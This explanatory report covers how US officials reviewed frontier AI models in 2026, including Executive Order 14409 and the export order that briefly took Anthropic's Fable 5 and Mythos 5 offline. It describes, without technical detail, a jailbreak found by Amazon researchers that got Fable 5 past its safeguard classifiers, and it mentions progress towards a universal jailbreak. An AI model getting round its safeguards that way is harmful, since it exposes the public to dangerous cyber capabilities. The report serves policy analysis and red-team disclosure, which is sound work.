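# Formal pre-release review and negotiated release conditions for frontier AI models

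## What governments do before a frontier model is released

Pre-release review is a government's examination of an AI model before the developer releases it to the public. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For most of these systems' short history, the developer alone chose the release date. Since 2023, governments have taken a growing part in that choice, largely because a model that can repair software can also help someone break into it, and because officials fear similar help with biological weapons.

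Governments review some frontier models before release under a *published review regime*, whose rules, thresholds and procedures are public and apply to every developer in scope. The alternative is *negotiated release conditions*, the terms a government and one developer agree on for releasing a particular model. A developer can work out where it stands under a published regime before speaking to any official, but with negotiated conditions it has to talk to the government to find out.

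### Consent and publicity

It is easy to confuse two questions about these arrangements. Does the developer need the government's consent to release the model? And can outsiders read the rules? A system that demands consent may be entirely public, and a voluntary one may be secret, so the answer to one question says little about the other. All four combinations are possible:

| | Anyone can read the rules | The rules or terms are not public |
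|---|---|---|
| **Developer needs consent** | US drug approval; China's registration of AI services before public launch | The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government lifted by agreement |
| **Developer does not need consent** | The reporting duties of US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | The US testing agreements of 2024 and 2026; the classified threshold of Executive Order 14409 (2026) |

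The export order fits least well. Export law is public, but officials need not publish their conditions for lifting an order against one company's model. Negotiation also happens under published rules. Drug companies, for example, bargain with regulators over the conditions of an approval, but within limits set by statute.

Developers can also come to need government consent in practice to release a model, even though no law requires it. This is called *de facto licensing*. Outsiders have trouble proving that it exists, because a company that gives in to a request has reasons to present the result as its own decision, and the officials who made the request have reasons to call it cooperation.

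### What a government can ask for

The possible requests run, roughly, from cheap to expensive for the developer:

- Notice that a model is in training or close to release.
- Early access, so that government testers can examine the model before the public gets it. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards (measures, such as a classifier that blocks requests, meant to stop misuse), because the testers want to measure the underlying capability.
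- Changes to the safeguards, usually after testers have found a way around them.
- A limited preview, meaning a release restricted to a small list of trusted partners, the organisations that may use a model before the general public.
- Delay.
- Withdrawal of a model that customers are already using.

The last of these has happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials can pursue any item on the list by statute, by contract or by informal request over the phone. A request puts more pressure on a company that sells to the government or is fighting it in court.

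### From reporting duties to Mythos

The first US rules aimed at frontier models only required developers to report information. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, relying in section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers to report, on an ongoing basis, their training activities and the security around them; who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how the weights were protected; and the results of red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, influence over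 real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers could calculate for themselves, before training started, whether a model would exceed the threshold. Section 4.2 did not give officials the power to refuse or postpone a release.

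President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. He revoked 77 other executive actions at the same time; the order is item (ggg) in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI for voluntary testing of their models. The institute would receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US institute has since become the Center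 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

The administration changed its mind about a larger role because of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain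 critical software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws first.

That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury to warn them. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* treats this as a legal problem for the banks, because they received a serious warning but have no document showing what it was.

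Anthropic said it was holding Mythos back because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Three days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, gave a different account on Fox News. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that he described Anthropic as agreeing to withhold the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Both accounts could be true, since a company can agree to what it already intended, but the timing of the release depends on the government only in Hassett's account.

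The next disagreement was about the size of the preview. Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies, for a total of about 120 organisations, and the White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and a shortage of computing power as the objections. The administration was meanwhile seeking wider access to Mythos for itself, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported after a White House meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic replied that compute was not a constraint and that it was having "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported on 1 May. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed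 another one* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expanded the group by another 150 organisations by 2 June. This was an early form of negotiated release conditions, in which no law required Anthropic to clear its partner list with anyone and no published rule capped the number of partners.

The testing programme grew over the same weeks. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's directives. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and says testing can take place in classified settings. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the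 deals from its website within a week. NIST's version outlines the programme but does not give results for any model.

### The order Trump did not sign, and the one he did

By early May officials were discussing something more formal. The plan became an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and the White House invited the leaders of the big AI companies to watch the president sign it on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

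Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the AI executive order and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had spoken beforehand with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, an adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that a voluntary review would become de facto licensing and slow American companies down. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites Politico for another explanation, that too few chief executives could come to the photo opportunity. These explanations are compatible, but Trump gave his own on the record, while the other two come from press reports of private conversations and plans.

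The draft order also gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days before trusted partners got it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, conceded that this was a real disadvantage in a fast race. They also doubted whether CAISI had enough staff, because companies had released six models in one recent three-month period. An industry source asked Axios whether a company sharing a model with Washington for 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests, as the UK does through its AISI.

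Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, without a ceremony. News reports that day could not say how far it differed from the abandoned version, but the leaked draft is almost identical to the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The period of "up to 90 days" became "up to 30 days". The list of officials to consult now included the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, where the draft had named the director without the Secretary. The other changes were to wording. The disclaimer of any licensing power was already in the version Trump refused to sign. CIO Dive reported that technology executives and some Trump advisers had thought 90 days too long, and the two texts suggest that the shorter period was the concession they got.

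Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Most of the order deals with the government's own computer defences. Section 3 covers model release and gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a review process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead that work. NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult, and the order does not mention CAISI, which held the existing agreements and had carried out the 40 evaluations.

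Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The 2023 threshold was 10^26 computing operations. Testing what a model can do to a computer network is a better measure of danger than counting operations, but a developer knows how much computing it has used and cannot check its model against a secret threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray made this point to its clients, adding that classified criteria also avoid notice and comment, the usual procedure by which US agencies publish a proposed rule and take public objections before adopting it.

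Some secrecy may be justified, because if the test questions leak, developers can train their models to pass and attackers learn what the government worries about. This is a much stronger reason to keep the test's contents secret than to keep the threshold secret.

Under section 3(a), the director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Read strictly, this lets the director set the threshold, but the order is less explicit about who decides whether an individual model meets it. Ropes & Gray and the early press reports understood the NSA to decide both. That is the natural reading in practice, since the threshold is secret and only whoever keeps it can apply it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government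 could use it against companies it was in conflict with. He cited Anthropic, which was in litigation with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models.

The rest of the scheme is a "voluntary framework" that the agencies were to design with developers. The agencies had one by August but did not publish it. The framework's first element, in section 3(b)(i) of the order, lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The order sets no deadline for the answer.

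*Access for up to 30 days, section 3(b)(ii).* A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly described this as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners, such as banks, utilities or software companies, may have the model before everyone else does. Section 3 also doesn't define a pass or a fail. If the testers find something alarming, they have no power under the section to demand a fix, though nothing in it assures the developer that they won't ask for one. Developers are promised "appropriate" protection for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, with the terms left to the framework.

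Under section 3(b)(iii), developers may "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The section sets no criteria for choosing among candidates and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the company and the government. They had already disagreed in the spring, over the 70 companies Anthropic wanted to add. A bank with early access can repair its systems before attackers have comparable tools, while its competitors wait. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet issued with the order, the White House denies that the administration is "in the business of picking winners and losers". Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft order, which had the same wording on partner selection,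 gave officials a way to do this, but they supported it anyway because they considered the drawback worth accepting.

Under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, the order therefore belongs in the cell of the grid where developers need no consent and outsiders cannot read the rules. Section 3 has no penalty for developers that do not participate, and the Congressional Research Service warned that gaps would open if major developers stayed out.

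The main dispute about the order was whether practice would match its text. Ropes & Gray expected companies to face growing pressure to take part. Once most competitors had joined, a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and might face informal demands, and the voluntary framework would start to work as a standard of care. Frazier and Rozenshtein responded to the same worry by arguing that, without an order, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. The former White House adviser Dean Ball had called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Their argument holds for the spring of 2026, because the dispute over Mythos took place without a framework. It is weaker as a defense of this framework, which keeps its threshold secret and so retains some of the opacity it was supposed to remove.

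Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its officials. This is boilerplate, and the same sentence closes the 2025 order that revoked Executive Order 14110. It matters more here because section 3 contains several provisions that look like promises to developers. If the government keeps a model for 45 days, the developer cannot sue to enforce the 30-day limit under the order alone. A company that officials remove from a partner list cannot sue under section 3(b)(iii) alone, and a developer cannot use section 3(c) alone to have a court strike down a demand that amounts to a licence. Each would need to rely on another law.

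The disclaimer in section 3(c) is also limited by its opening words, "Nothing in this section". Officials cannot use section 3 as a source of licensing power, but they keep any powers they hold elsewhere, and section 5(a) expressly preserves every agency's existing legal authority. That includes export control, under which the government can require a licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national. The administration used this authority on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

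## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an export order lifted by agreement

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, one week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to its Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale. Anthropic relied on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to stop the public from using the hacking skills that had led it to hold back Mythos Preview. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* explains that Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days because some attacks only show up across many requests.

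Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, and the company switched both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials cleared Mythos 5 for selected US organisations on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

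Before the launch, Anthropic told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters report published by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both sources were on Anthropic's side of the dispute. No law provided for approval, so any approval would have been informal, and it did not protect the company three days later.

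### 11 and 12 June

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer requests its safeguards should have blocked. They reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

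Accounts of the Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

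If Anthropic's source has the times right, the 90-minute deadline ran out at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic received any legal order. On that timeline, the government first made a request by phone and turned to export law after the company declined. Some later summaries instead attach the deadline to the letter.

### Two accounts of the trigger

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account on X over the weekend, writing that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the post as saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that officials would never have acted if the company had moved to fix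 or pause the model.

Anthropic gave its account the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models on such grounds across the industry, nobody would be able to release a new one.

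The two sides disagree more about how serious the events were than about what happened. The administration saw Fable's safeguards as the barrier between the public and Mythos, so any flaw in them was alarming, whatever it exposed first. This also explains why an official told Axios that no other company's model counted as a threat, since in the official's view none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic answered that the flaw had exposed nothing specific to Mythos.

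Anthropic supported that answer with tests, which it published in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) when the order ended. Three models less capable than Fable 5 (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Amazon's researchers had also obtained code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the statement of 12 June did not mention. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

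Anthropic ran these tests itself. They cover only what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, so they cannot show how far a determined attacker would have got with the same technique. But the government has published no evidence that the technique allows more than that. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the official response "seems way out of line" with its contents. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical case. Its conduct is harder to defend, because it had called Mythos too dangerous for general release and could have paused Fable for a few days while it checked.

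Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. More than 80 people signed it that day, and close to 150 had signed by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) two days later. The signatories included the chief executive of Sophos, the security chief of Zoom and a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. They wanted rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and no more restrictive than public safety requires.

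Some people who work in security criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down capabilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, cofounder of an AI security startup, pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos because Anthropic reserved it for Glasswing partners. That is a fair objection to part of the argument, but it doesn't apply to Fable 5, which anyone could buy.

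The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency objected to the Mythos partner list. The administration had approved the 111 organisations Anthropic submitted, many of them overseas, but the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company after the government asked.

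Others suspected retaliation. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over its supply-chain-risk label, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the export order by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. His post was hostile, but Lutnick, not Hegseth, signed the order, and within a day Sacks said he wanted Fable back on sale as soon as possible. The outside evidence is consistent with an administration that already distrusted Anthropic and then got a reason to act.

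Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. Commerce has not published an evaluation from before 12 June.

### How an is-informed letter works

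Lutnick's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations govern civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule that covers every exporter, but it can also use an *is-informed letter* to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a named item. The letter takes effect immediately, without prior public comment.

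BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore treats the instrument as nothing new, but describes the breadth of this order, which applied to every foreign national in the world, as unprecedented.

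*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg account carried in News Times, gives the letter's main terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model, re-exporting it or transferring it within a foreign country. Such a licence lets one exporter carry out specified transactions, unlike a general permission, which any exporter can use. The requirement covered all destinations and every "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties and described how to apply, but gave no factual basis for the order.

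He cited two legal authorities. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

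Neither fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule is about particular countries, yet Lutnick's order also applied to a Canadian office worker. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some basis, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that fear. The jailbreak, which dominated the public argument, is also a different concern from the one in the letter. The two are connected if a foreign intelligence service could use the jailbreak, but Lutnick did not make that connection in writing.

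The second authority requires Commerce to go through an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology, under section 4817(b)(2)(B). In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether Commerce had done so (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler testified in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one. His partial answer addressed the is-informed letter as an instrument, but not the statutory authority that Lutnick cited in it.

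The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a customer in Canada, the application would have received a wider review than the order that required it.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals shut out everyone

Anthropic could have blocked users outside the United States with ordinary location checks, and Axios reported that it was already keeping foreign adversaries out. The difficulty came from *deemed exports*. Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The rule dates from a time when the concern was engineers learning a process in a US laboratory or factory and taking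 it home.

To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality and immigration status of every user. It did not collect that information and could not reliably check it in real time. Companies also build models into their own software, so a request from an American firm's account may come from an employee or contractor of any nationality. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that automated tools passing requests to Fable 5 could put them in the same position.

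A company with several months might have built a system for checking identity documents, but the export order took effect as soon as it arrived and carried criminal penalties. Anthropic's own foreign staff also lost access, including people it might have needed to repair the safeguards.

Lutnick's letter may not have required Anthropic to shut down the service. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) On that reading, Anthropic only had to keep foreigners away from the model itself, stored on its servers, and customers could have kept using the service. But Anthropic's executives would have had to risk prosecution over an unsettled point of law.

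### Is using a hosted model an export?

Customers use Fable 5 by sending prompts over the internet to servers that Anthropic controls, which send back answers. They never receive a copy of the model. Whether Commerce can control this access under export law depends on what it thinks has crossed the border.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered three possibilities. A control on the model weights is the easiest to fit into the regulations, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on the servers, so this control would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers.

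A control on outputs would apply to customers, since they receive the outputs. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the "development" or "use" of controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Anthropic's description of the order suggested the third possibility, a control on any access at all. Rozenshtein thought the government could defend such a control only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably block the dangerous outputs.

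He concluded that the legal basis was plausible, but he wrote this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter weakens the output theory. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick required a licence for the models by name. Lutnick did not mention outputs or identify any controlled item that those outputs might help someone build. That left the government defending the broadest position, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export.

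Commerce's earlier guidance contradicts this. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely, provided it hands over no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the cloud industry relies on these opinions and BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a "release" has to reveal technology and that potential access alone is not enough.

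The regulations also apply the deemed-export rule to source code, which people write and can read, but not to object code, the version a machine runs. Object code is exempt even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from it, and Fable users receive less than object code.

The best argument for Commerce is *distillation*, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Access can then transfer some of the capability without transferring the weights. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. The essay responds by citing the rule on object code. If BIS does not count a program as released merely because someone might laboriously reverse-engineer it, the possibility of distillation should not make every chat a release. This is persuasive as a reading of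 the current regulations but less satisfying as policy, because distillation may capture more of a model's value than reverse engineering usually captures of a program's.

The Biden administration came close to regulating models directly in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models but did not restrict access to running models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying that it "stifled American innovation". The rule's formal status is less clear. Mayer Brown describes a policy of non-enforcement, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) refers to a weights category that BIS does not enforce. Either way, the administration gave up a published control on weights and thirteen months later imposed a broader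 control on a single company by letter.

Congress seems to have thought that Commerce lacked the power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS could already do so. Courts are cautious about this kind of inference, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, but it supports the same conclusion as the three opinions.

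Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption under Section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations, because Fable 5 had a very large number of users. But this would have been hard to reconcile with its other defence, that customers never receive the model.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The evidence supports him, at least for ordinary customers, but Commerce's case is much stronger for the few foreign employees who handle the weights.

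Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before any court had settled the question. Anthropic itself chose to negotiate. Export decisions are unusually hard to challenge in court.

### Two letters from Lutnick

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which became harder each week it went without its best models.

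When the talks resumed, Tom Brown, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, now dealt with Lutnick, while Amodei kept his distance. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying that this change reduced friction. Lutnick had addressed the 12 June order to Amodei, but he addressed both letters lifting it to Brown.

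The first, dated 26 June, cleared Mythos 5 for organisations named in an Annex A and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of cleared organisations at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had used Mythos earlier in the month. Foreign governments and companies had to keep waiting, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, although it was the version with more safeguards.

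The second letter, on 30 June, removed the controls on both models. The table uses the passages quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* and in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

| | Letter of 26 June | Letter of 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| **What Lutnick cleared** | Mythos 5, for the organisations in Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with no licence requirement for any user |
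| **What Anthropic had committed to** | Work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" | Detect and address security risks proactively; work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases; inform it of malicious activity |
| **What Lutnick could still do** | Adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change"; alter the list of organisations "at any time" | Reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments" |
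| **What Lutnick left out** | Criteria for joining or leaving the list; the steps still needed to free Fable 5 | Criteria for reimposing controls; any right to notice, a hearing or an appeal |

Lutnick's two letters removed the need for a licence, first for some users and then for all, instead of granting one. The official process, in which a company applies and several departments review the application, therefore played no part in the outcome, which one cabinet secretary negotiated with the company.

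The reserved power adds little in law, because BIS can send an is-informed letter whenever it believes the regulations allow one. In practice, Lutnick tied the return of controls to a failure to keep Anthropic's commitments, which made him the judge of whether the company was keeping them. One commitment was to address security risks "proactively", which no one can measure. Spencer Fane's lawyers stressed that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that the letter gives other developers no standard to follow. The letter also gives nothing to customers, whose contracts the shutdown had disrupted.

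Mythos 5 also remained under a form of supervision after the order was lifted. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had restored the model to a set of US organisations and was continuing "to coordinate with the government" on the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. By then, no export rule required the company to seek approval. As in the spring, the partner list was subject to officials' agreement, and no basis for this had been published.

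### What Anthropic changed and promised

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic worked closely with the government to train it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new jailbreak. Anthropic expects researchers to find more jailbreaks and thinks that no developer can make a model fully resistant.

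The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. False alarms were already a complaint about Fable 5, because Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches harmless requests before dangerous ones. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got into the margin but no further. If so, the government's intervention widened the margin rather than closing a route to Mythos's abilities.

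CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Commentators have repeated this verdict, but it reached the public through Anthropic. It is also unclear whether "they" includes the old safeguards. If it does, the government's own testers thought well of the protections in place when Lutnick acted. CAISI's results would settle this, but they are not public. Testers outside the US government had been somewhat less reassuring. InfoQ notes that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress in early testing towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, although nobody had completed one.

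Anthropic's announcement describes future cooperation in much more detail than Lutnick's three commitments do. For any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and lend staff to the testers. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly, share the fixes so that officials can test them, and send its threat intelligence reports to the government before publishing them. It also promised joint research teams and "a significant compute allocation" for government work.

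Outsiders cannot tell which of these promises are terms of the settlement. Lutnick's phrase "protocols and standards" could cover early access or a good deal less. If Anthropic gave the testers two weeks with its next model when they wanted four, nobody outside the talks would know whether it had broken a commitment. Executive Order 14409 presents the same kind of access as voluntary, but for Anthropic it has become at least partly a condition of staying on the market.

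Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores each finding on four points: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first point. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the scoring rules, having just lost an argument about severity. But Lutnick gave no criteria for imposing or lifting the order, and a shared scale would at least have given both sides common criteria to argue over on 12 June.

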